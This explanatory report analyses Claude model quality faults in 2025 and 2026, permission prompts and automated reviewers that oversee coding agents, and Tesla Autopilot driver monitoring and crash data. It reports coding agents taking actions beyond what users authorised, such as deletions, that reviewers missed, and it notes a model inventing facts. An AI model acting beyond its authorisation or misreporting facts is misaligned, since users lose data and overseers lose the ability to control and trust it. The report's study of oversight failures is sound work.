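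| Fault | Began | Share of requests at first | Share at worst | Fixed | Days until fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests | 16% | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Not published | Not published | 28 August (Opus 4 and 4.1), 2 September (Sonnet 4) | 3 to 8 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Not published | Not published | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 |

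Anthropic must have identified each fault before fixing it, so the last column is an upper limit on how long identification took. The fix for the routing fault did not reach every platform until 18 September.

Anthropic seems to have found the corrupted output in some models before others. In its first notice, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that an update had degraded Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, until 28 August, and that it had since reversed the update. The dates match those of the corruption fault. If the same update caused both, Anthropic reversed it on the Opus models but left it running on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

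### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations on a change, has engineers spot-check the results, and releases it to a small group first. It acknowledges that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the error when it runs the program, correct it and pass the test, but the user still has to wait for the repair. In other cases, the user may get an email with a stray Thai word in it.

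The evaluations also did not run continuously on the live service. The routing fault was in the path that customers' requests took to a server, so a test that skipped this path could not detect it. The traffic change of 29 August made the fault much worse without altering the model, and a company that tests models has little reason to retest them after a change like that.

The compiler fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on how many requests a server was processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

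The three faults overlapped, produced different symptoms, and affected different models and hardware. On Amazon's cloud service, the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not occur. Taken together, the complaints looked like random, inconsistent degradation. When reports spiked on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the traffic change it had made that day.

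### How an average hides a 1% fault

In an invented example, a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 500 test tasks, and a fault then ruins 1% of its answers at random. The expected score falls from 70% to 69.3%. But chance alone typically moves a single run's score by about 2 points and the gap between two runs by about 2.9 points, roughly four times the fault's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fault at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 67,000 tasks in each run. If the model answers ten million requests a day, the fault ruins 100,000 answers daily.

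Benchmark scores can be noisier than they appear. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the way testers set up the computers can change scores on a coding benchmark by several percentage points.

Yet the same 500 answers contain about five ruined ones, which are hard to notice in the average because about 150 others fail for ordinary reasons. If a ruined answer has a recognisable mark, such as Thai characters in reply to an English question, a check for that mark will find at least one 99% of the time. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. But an answer from a misrouted request might be worse without having any such mark.

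An average over requests also hides how a fault is spread among users. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-up questions too. Suppose 1,000 users make 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests, or 400, go to a bad server. If those requests fall at random, about 330 users get a bad answer or two. If routing is perfectly sticky and each user works in one long session, eight users get only bad answers and the other 992 get none. The average is the same in both cases. During the actual fault, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong servers, and some were affected much more than others.

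### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality tests running continuously on its live systems, and better tools for investigating users' complaints. Complaints returned within months, along with a lasting suspicion that the company was quietly weakening its models to save money, which Anthropic denies.

By then MarginLab, an outside tracker, was running Claude Code on a coding benchmark every day. In January 2026 it showed a drop of about 4% over a month. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one of the creators of the SWE-bench coding benchmark objected that 50 tasks a day were too few and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab's threshold for a significant daily change was 14 points, which is about how much chance can move the score on 50 tasks if the model solves half of them. Running 300 tasks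 five times would lower that threshold to about 2.5 points.

Anthropic's Thariq then replied that the Claude Code team had found a fault introduced on 26 January and reversed it on 28 January. A two-day fault can hardly explain the month's decline. If the 4% was an average over 30 days, the model would have had to score about 60 points lower on both days. Much of the decline was therefore either noise or something the reply did not cover.

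A longer wave of complaints began in March. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced them to three changes.

| Change to Claude Code | In force | What internal tests showed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly less intelligence, much shorter waits on most tasks |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing wrong |
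| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | No loss of quality over several weeks |

Anthropic's tests correctly showed that the lower default caused a small loss in quality, and the company judged that most users would accept this in return for speed. Claude Code showed users a dialog about the change, and most kept the new setting, but this did not reliably show that they agreed with it. One user wrote on Hacker News that they had not known of the change until the quality collapsed, and that they had lost perhaps a day's work.

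A bug cleared Claude's old reasoning too often. As Claude works, it can normally reread its earlier reasoning and see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the older part once, when a user came back after an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of its reasons. The bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, which they reported as a separate problem.

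The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by staff. A test that always starts a new session would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic also hid the bug, one of them even from employees who tried the public version. InfoQ (2026) also points to staff using different versions of the program from customers. After it began investigating, Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

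The instruction to write less told Claude to keep text between its actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. That is about the size of the chance difference between two runs of the hypothetical 500-task test, so detecting it takes a careful comparison.

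### Whether the remedies of 2025 helped

The best evidence that Anthropic's checks improved after 2025 is that in 2026 it could confirm "immediately" that its API (the interface through which other programs call Claude) and the systems that run the model were unaffected. In 2025, it took weeks to find that those systems were at fault. But Anthropic does not say which tests it relied on in 2026, and that year's changes were all in Claude Code, a program that sits on top of those systems, so a test that sends questions straight to the model would still have passed.

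Anthropic again wrote that it had at first struggled to distinguish users' reports from normal variation in feedback, and again credited users with finding the problem. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), seven weeks passed between the first change and the explanation, and in that time users assumed the problem was on their end. The article argues that developers need a signal during an incident, and that a detailed account weeks later is no substitute.

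Faults that stop the service usually get a fix quickly. On 27 November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began failing more often than usual, and Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) shows a fix in place six minutes after the first public notice. Software can count failed requests, but a request that returns a worse answer still counts as successful.

The remedies of April 2026 check the product in a form closer to the one users receive. Anthropic committed to having more staff use the exact public version, running a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and gradually releasing any change that might reduce a model's intelligence. Gradual release helps with the noise because it can also serve as an A/B test.

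Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Given all the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but like OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the test used a known fault, and there was no figure for false alarms.

### How far to trust users' reports

Users found these faults, but they also report faults that do not exist. Willison notes that complaints about declining models often prove unfounded. In the January discussion, a developer who runs another AI product wrote that heavy users always say the model is getting worse, whatever the statistics show. Several times, the developer had announced an improvement that had not gone live, and users had written in to praise it.

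Users who keep records can provide better evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 stored Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found, according to InfoQ, that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team disputed part of this. He pointed out that since February, Claude Code had not displayed the model's reasoning by default, and the transcripts on users' computers no longer contained it. An analysis of those files could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was reasoning less. This is a sound objection to the claim about reasoning, but a much weaker one to the finding that the model had shifted from research to editing, which is visible in the tool calls.

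Cherny asked for examples, and one user sent the identifiers of five conversations. Cherny read them and reported that the model had invented facts, such as a version number, on turns where it had done no reasoning, and had been right on turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how long to think, and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the conversations soon reported similar failures with the feature off. Anthropic's April account does not list this feature among the causes, so either the suspicion was wrong or the account is incomplete.

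### What engineers may read

Cherny could read those five conversations because the user had submitted them. Anthropic's rules limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly ones that nobody has reported. Anthropic wrote that in 2025 these limits kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

There are good reasons to limit access to conversations. People give Claude their employers' code and ask it about their health and marriages, and they have not agreed to let a stranger read those conversations to diagnose a misconfigured server. Wider access would also give a dishonest employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, more data to steal. Some business customers buy contracts under which the provider keeps no records.

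Privacy rules protect users but also leave them with bad answers for longer. Users can agree to share a conversation by pressing a feedback button, which partly resolves this conflict but produces a skewed sample. People who blame themselves for a bad answer, or do not notice that it is bad, do not press the button. In 2025 Anthropic promised tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

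Privacy rules probably delayed the diagnosis of these faults more than their detection. In 2026 Anthropic's employees were using Claude Code and no privacy rule kept them from looking at their own sessions, but they missed the bug too. Much of the useful evidence also isn't private. Counting the ordinary requests sent to the long-context servers would probably have revealed the routing fault without anyone reading them, and a program can search answers for stray Thai characters and report only the total.

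Testing on the live service avoids the conflict because the company writes the questions and sends them along the same path as users' requests. One test question a minute would have reached the wrong servers about 11 times a day even when the fault affected only 0.8% of requests. The company would still have had to notice that the answers were worse or record which server gave them. The questions also have to resemble real use. A stream of new questions would never have included a session that a user had left open during a long break.

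## Permission prompts in coding agents: approval without review

Anthropic and OpenAI leave part of the oversight of their coding agents to users. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). OpenAI's Codex asks less often. By default, it may read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands in a sandbox, and it needs approval for anything beyond that (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

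The prompts give a person control over actions that a later check of the code would miss. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

This design assumes that users read each request, can tell from it what will happen, and refuse what they do not want. Even attentive users cannot always tell what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents. In 80, the agent acted without a prompt, in some cases because users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per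 session.

### How often users say yes

Anthropic's engineering account reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The company gives no sample or period for either figure, so the two do not establish a trend. Users rejected plans that Claude presented for approval much more often, 39% of the time.

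The 97% also covers only the prompts that users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules broad enough to have the same effect. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users, in which case nearly half had in effect turned off the prompts for shell commands, or only of those who wrote a rule, in which case about a quarter had. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

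Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by experience, covering all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. It counts a session as fully auto-approved if Claude runs without any manual approval. A *turn* lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn takes about 45 seconds.

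| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

So experienced users check fewer actions in advance but step in more often while the agent works. Anthropic concludes that they still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

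### Why the approval rate settles little

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 30 of them are for something the user would not want. A careful user refuses exactly those 30. Another user refuses 30 requests at random without reading any, and on average catches about one of the bad ones. Both users approve 97% of requests, so the approval rate doesn't show which of them reviewed the requests.

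A high approval rate may simply mean that most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves around 99% of the requests that reach it, and boredom can't explain that rate. Judging reviewers' attention from an approval rate requires knowing how many of the requests should have been refused.

This limits what a log can prove. An entry that reads "approved" might mean that the user studied the command, clicked without looking, or wrote a rule months ago that let it through. A company that offered such entries as evidence of human oversight under the EU's AI Act would need to distinguish these cases. Software can record whether a person or a rule gave the approval, what text was on the screen and how long it stayed there. If a long command was on the screen for only two seconds, the user probably didn't read it, but a longer time is weak evidence that they did.

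Products that learn from a user's past approvals have the same problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

### What developers do instead of reading everything

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, three researchers at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 used agents daily, and twelve worked at the same company as the researchers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four kinds of oversight work:

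- Before a task, developers write standing instructions and lists of things the agent must not do.
- They plan the work with the agent and break it into small pieces.
- They watch the agent as it works.
- They review the result.

The developers talked most about reviewing results. They rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning. When they noticed trouble during a task, it was usually from a rough sign such as an unusually long run.

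They also described shortcuts they took when reviewing. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd. Developers tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs here of *automation bias*, a tendency to accept what an automated system produces without enough checking. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but they knew little that would help them spot a mistake.

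The developers said they worked this way because agents produced a great deal of code, and code they had not written was slow to understand. Each time an agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to reread everything in case the fix had changed something else. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so some preferred to stop it and start over. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, but a shortcut's safety depends on what it leaves out. Tests check the code but not the agent's other actions, so the agent in the invented example that deleted a colleague's backup files would have passed all of them.

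Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not always review the agents' actions as carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This measure is broad, since it would count someone who studies every deletion but routinely approves requests to read files. More worryingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without a close look more often than those who did not. Heavy users of agents may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the survey cannot establish whether that explains the difference.

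In 2026, after 18 interviews, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners more detailed questions. Nearly half (47.7%) said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. About three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so most pay more attention when the risk is higher. But a third said they had become less careful over time, and people may under-report this. One interviewee said they were concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

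Repetition and growing trust can both wear down a user's attention to permission prompts. Repetition makes a warning easy to ignore whatever the user thinks of the agent. Growing trust is harder to fault because it seems to rest on evidence, but a run of good behaviour is weak evidence about rare failures. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a user would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful requests in the first 50, and the agent would then look the same as one that never fails.

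### Have experienced users moved to watching?

The figures on interruptions are the best evidence that experienced users have found a sensible alternative to approving every step. The interview study seems to contradict them, but its participants gave their agents small, quick tasks that leave little to watch, and the interviews predate most of Anthropic's data. By the summer of 2026, 69.2% of respondents to a survey by Salerno and colleagues said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 40.2% said that they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers.

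Anthropic's data leave gaps in the argument, however. The two trends come from the same population, but the company has not published how often users interrupt in sessions where they approve everything automatically, so the extra interruptions could come from other sessions, in which users are still reading prompts. Experienced users in the sample are also unusual, since someone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code's default settings steer newcomers towards approving each action.

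In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude classified by reason, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have done so. Wu and colleagues likewise found that developers step in when an agent has misunderstood the task, picked a poor approach or changed more than they asked for.

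Interruption works well for problems like these, which unfold over minutes. But a command that deletes a database may finish in a second, before a person watching can react. There is no good substitute for checking an irreversible action beforehand, and users who approve everything automatically have given up that check.

So the evidence supports the claim that experienced users supervise the direction of the work, but it does not show that they would stop a rare and destructive action. To find out, a company would have to follow the same users over time and compare how often they refuse or interrupt risky and harmless actions. If approval has become a habit, users should refuse risky actions hardly more often than harmless ones, and refuse less often as they see more prompts. If users have instead switched from approving each action to watching the agent work, those who approve automatically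 should still stop risky actions in time about as often as those who see prompts. The most direct test is to plant a dangerous request and see which users catch it.

### One planted command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

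This strongly supports the habit explanation, but it probably overstates the problem for ordinary work, because the testers were in a test environment with no code or data of their own to lose. The decline over a session may also partly reflect that the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who read least from the start. Choosing the moment of the dangerous command at random would rule this out, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so. Even if real users were three times as alert, they would still miss most of these commands.

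People can do better than this with other prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required. Overall, they approved about 73% of actions.

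Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and gave the amount or the recipient. That may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result, but the bad requests were also far more common (seven in 18), and the session was too short to cause much fatigue. Nobody has yet tested the same prompts with one bad request among a hundred good ones.

### Automated review in place of the prompt

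*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, finds that the commercial products often make users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they have little or no control over. Companies have been moving users towards the reviewer. Anthropic launched its version, auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August.

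In auto mode, Claude's read-only actions and its edits to files inside the project go ahead without review. A separate classifier model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web access. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user.

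Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions using OpenAI's auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often. OpenAI later replayed the feature on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

How often these reviewers miss a dangerous action depends heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to this difference in tasks.

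| Reviewer | Test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | The planted commands | 86.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same planted commands | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |
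| Codex auto-review | Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of Anthropic's own figures, but it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The full system also blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff (0.4%).

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy something up does not authorise every deletion that would make it tidier. Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Users can judge what they authorised better than the classifier can, because they know what they meant. Anthropic therefore calls auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads each one.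 It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so 110 would have got past both.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work they were doing. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, so if the systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the harmful share there will look low even if auto mode is no safer.

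Automated review in auto mode allows edits inside a project on the assumption that people can check them later with version control, the software that records every change to the code. It therefore still depends on the reviewers who skim the changes or trust the tests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security, and that companies need other kinds of monitoring against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

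OpenAI checked how much friction auto-review adds by running it on requests that its staff had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them, which shows that it would seldom get in the way, but not that the staff were right to approve. If some of them had approved requests out of habit, auto-review could score well by repeating their mistakes.

People still decide some of the cases that the automated reviewer refuses to approve. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review refused seven of these. Codex found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Claude Code goes back to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Approving almost everything does little damage when nearly all of 720 requests are harmless, but it is riskier when the user sees only the few doubtful ones.

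Yan's study gives no sign that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. A second group of 44 participants saw only ten prompts, because a model had already cleared the eight actions it judged safe. They blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, a slightly smaller share than the people who had to answer all 18 prompts.

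## Tesla Autopilot: crash data and driver monitoring that missed much of what mattered

A driver using Tesla's Autopilot has to watch the system and step in when needed, like a developer whose coding agent runs without approval prompts, but may have only seconds to act. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a *Level 2* system, the industry's term for automation that a driver must supervise constantly.

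Tesla had two main ways to check how this worked in practice. A sensor measured the force the driver put on the steering wheel, as a sign of attention. After a crash, the car sent data to Tesla over the mobile network, usually only if an airbag or similar device had gone off.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas using it kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at earlier accidents. It closed the investigation, EA22-002, on 25 April 2024, after Tesla had recalled two million cars. In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

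### Steering force as a proxy for attention

Tesla's check on driver attention measures force on the steering wheel, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. Some drivers found the check easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). Steering force is a proxy for attention. OpenAI also relied on a proxy, users' thumbs-up ratings, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

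NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) has the best evidence on the hands-on-wheel sensor. It covers 16 collisions with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. Where there was video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all eleven crashes with more detailed data, the car recorded hands on the wheel before impact, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. Nine of the eleven cars gave no attention warning until the final minute, and four of those gave none at all during that period of Autopilot use.

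In a wider set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers (86%) had their hands on the wheel in the last second before impact. This is weaker evidence, because a startled driver may grab the wheel at that point.

NHTSA inferred that drivers may have been complying with Tesla's monitoring as designed. If so, a more sensitive sensor would not have helped. Holding the wheel can become a habit, like clicking "approve", and continue after the driver stops watching the road.

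All these figures come from crashes, so they can't be used to estimate how often the sensor is wrong in ordinary driving. If 95% of all Autopilot drivers had their hands on the wheel at a given moment, a figure of 86% among those who crashed would suggest that the sensor had some value. To measure the sensor's recall, researchers would need a sample of ordinary trips in which someone had independently judged the driver's attention, for example from cabin video. The eleven crashes do show that a driver could satisfy the sensor and still miss a hazard in plain view.

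The other closing document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), explains that Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to steer, and that Autosteer switched off if the driver overcame the resistance. Other makers' systems paused and then resumed. A Tesla driver therefore had to apply enough force for the driver-monitoring sensor to detect, but not enough to cancel Autosteer. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, drivers seem to have cancelled it without meaning to, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

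### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

The agency reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to 30 August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Its staff analysed 446 in detail, using video, crash recorders and the cars' logs. For the other 510, all from the final year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

| What NHTSA found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
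| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| *Set aside:* another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| *Set aside:* too little information | 131 | 4 |
| *Set aside:* Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| *Set aside:* car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
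| *Set aside:* other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

That left 467 crashes in the first three groups. Thirteen of them were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA is right to write "at least 13", since four more fatal crashes had too little data to classify.

For 109 of the head-on and rear-end collisions in the top row, staff could work out how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them it was at least five seconds, and in 19 of those at least ten. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 155 metres in five seconds. Staff also had records of the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. NHTSA judged that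 an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

Late reactions are common in crash data because drivers who brake in time don't crash, so the percentages can't prove that Autopilot made drivers less attentive. NHTSA's stronger argument is that the cars' own checks had passed many of these drivers and that Tesla compared poorly with other manufacturers. NHTSA questioned twelve of those manufacturers, tested rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver checks with a system that ran in a wide range of conditions.

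The mix of crashes also depended on how NHTSA learned of them. Collisions with something ahead made up 32% of the detailed group but only 13% of the later one. The later crashes were all reported under an order that requires carmakers to report crashes, which may have brought in more minor ones. Neither share reliably represents Autopilot crashes in general.

### Crashes that Tesla did not hear about

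Tesla receives a crash notice only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Even then, according to NHTSA, it largely gets data only for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device (one fired by a small explosive charge), such as an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner. In the agency's 2021 crash data, airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot on for which Tesla received no notice.

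Airbags deploy in an even smaller share of all crashes, because many crashes are never reported to police. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported, and adds that damage-only crashes make up about 72% of those in the police data. These figures imply about 2,200 total crashes for every 1,000 reported to police. If every crash with an airbag deployment is reported, airbags deploy in roughly 8% of all crashes.

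Counting airbag crashes is reasonable, since they tend to be serious, but comparing them with a count that includes milder crashes is misleading. Airbags deploy in about 18% of police-reported crashes. If the maker of a car exactly as safe as average counts only its airbag crashes and compares them with all police-reported crashes, the car will look about 5.6 times safer than average (1 ÷ 0.18).

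Comparing carmakers by report counts is biased against Tesla, because most of its rivals rely on customers to report a crash and so never learn of some that Tesla's cars would transmit. By August 2025 Tesla had filed 2,308 of the more than 2,600 reports under NHTSA's order, according to heise's *US authority investigates*, though it also has the largest fleet of cars covered by the order. NHTSA writes that it did not rely on a simple comparison of report counts.

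### How a crash rate can flatter driver assistance

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Both figures are for Teslas, so the airbag threshold does not explain the gap. But Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, where crashes are rarer.

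As an invented example, suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and Teslas crash once per 5 million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere, with or without it. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways and only 40% of manual miles are, the overall rates will be one crash per 3.6 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.5 million without, so Autopilot will seem 2.4 times safer.

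Tesla now separates highways from other roads when it reports on Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Level 2 system that also drives on city streets. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls this a good start but finds the definition of a highway unclear. In November 2025 Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions with FSD than the US average. Koopman went through the underlying distances:

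| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Average US vehicle | 1.5 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with its active safety features | 5 million |
| Tesla using FSD | 8.9 million |

By these figures, a Tesla on FSD goes 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle, but only 1.8 times as far as a manually driven Tesla. Most of the 5.9-fold difference comes from comparing Teslas and their owners with a national fleet whose average car is more than 12 years old.

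Koopman doubts even the 1.8 figure. Drivers probably use FSD for the easier miles, and there are reports that it switches off in sun glare, leaving the difficult stretch to the driver. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds before the crash, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. Of the 55 crashes in which drivers accidentally cancelled Autosteer, 12 happened five seconds or more afterwards, so a five-second rule could have excluded about a fifth of them.

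A longer window also includes crashes that the system did not cause. In a fatal crash in Texas, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A fair count requires using the longer window and then examining each case, as NHTSA did with its 956 cases.

### Tesla's case for its figures

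Tesla considers the comparison between its own cars the most direct and statistically valid, because it covers the same fleet and data system. For the national average, it uses a federal sample of crashes where at least one car was towed, which it considers the closest match in severity to its own count. It acknowledges that its assumptions could make that average too high or too low, but calls the safety gain from FSD "clear and undeniable".

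In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal disputed the choice of baseline in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that draws on a Reuters investigation. Tow trucks remove many cars whose airbags never deployed, and the federal data has a separate category for airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used. Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* summarises the Reuters finding as a threefold inflation. If that applies to the sevenfold claim, the remaining advantage is a little over twofold, before correcting for the age of the cars.

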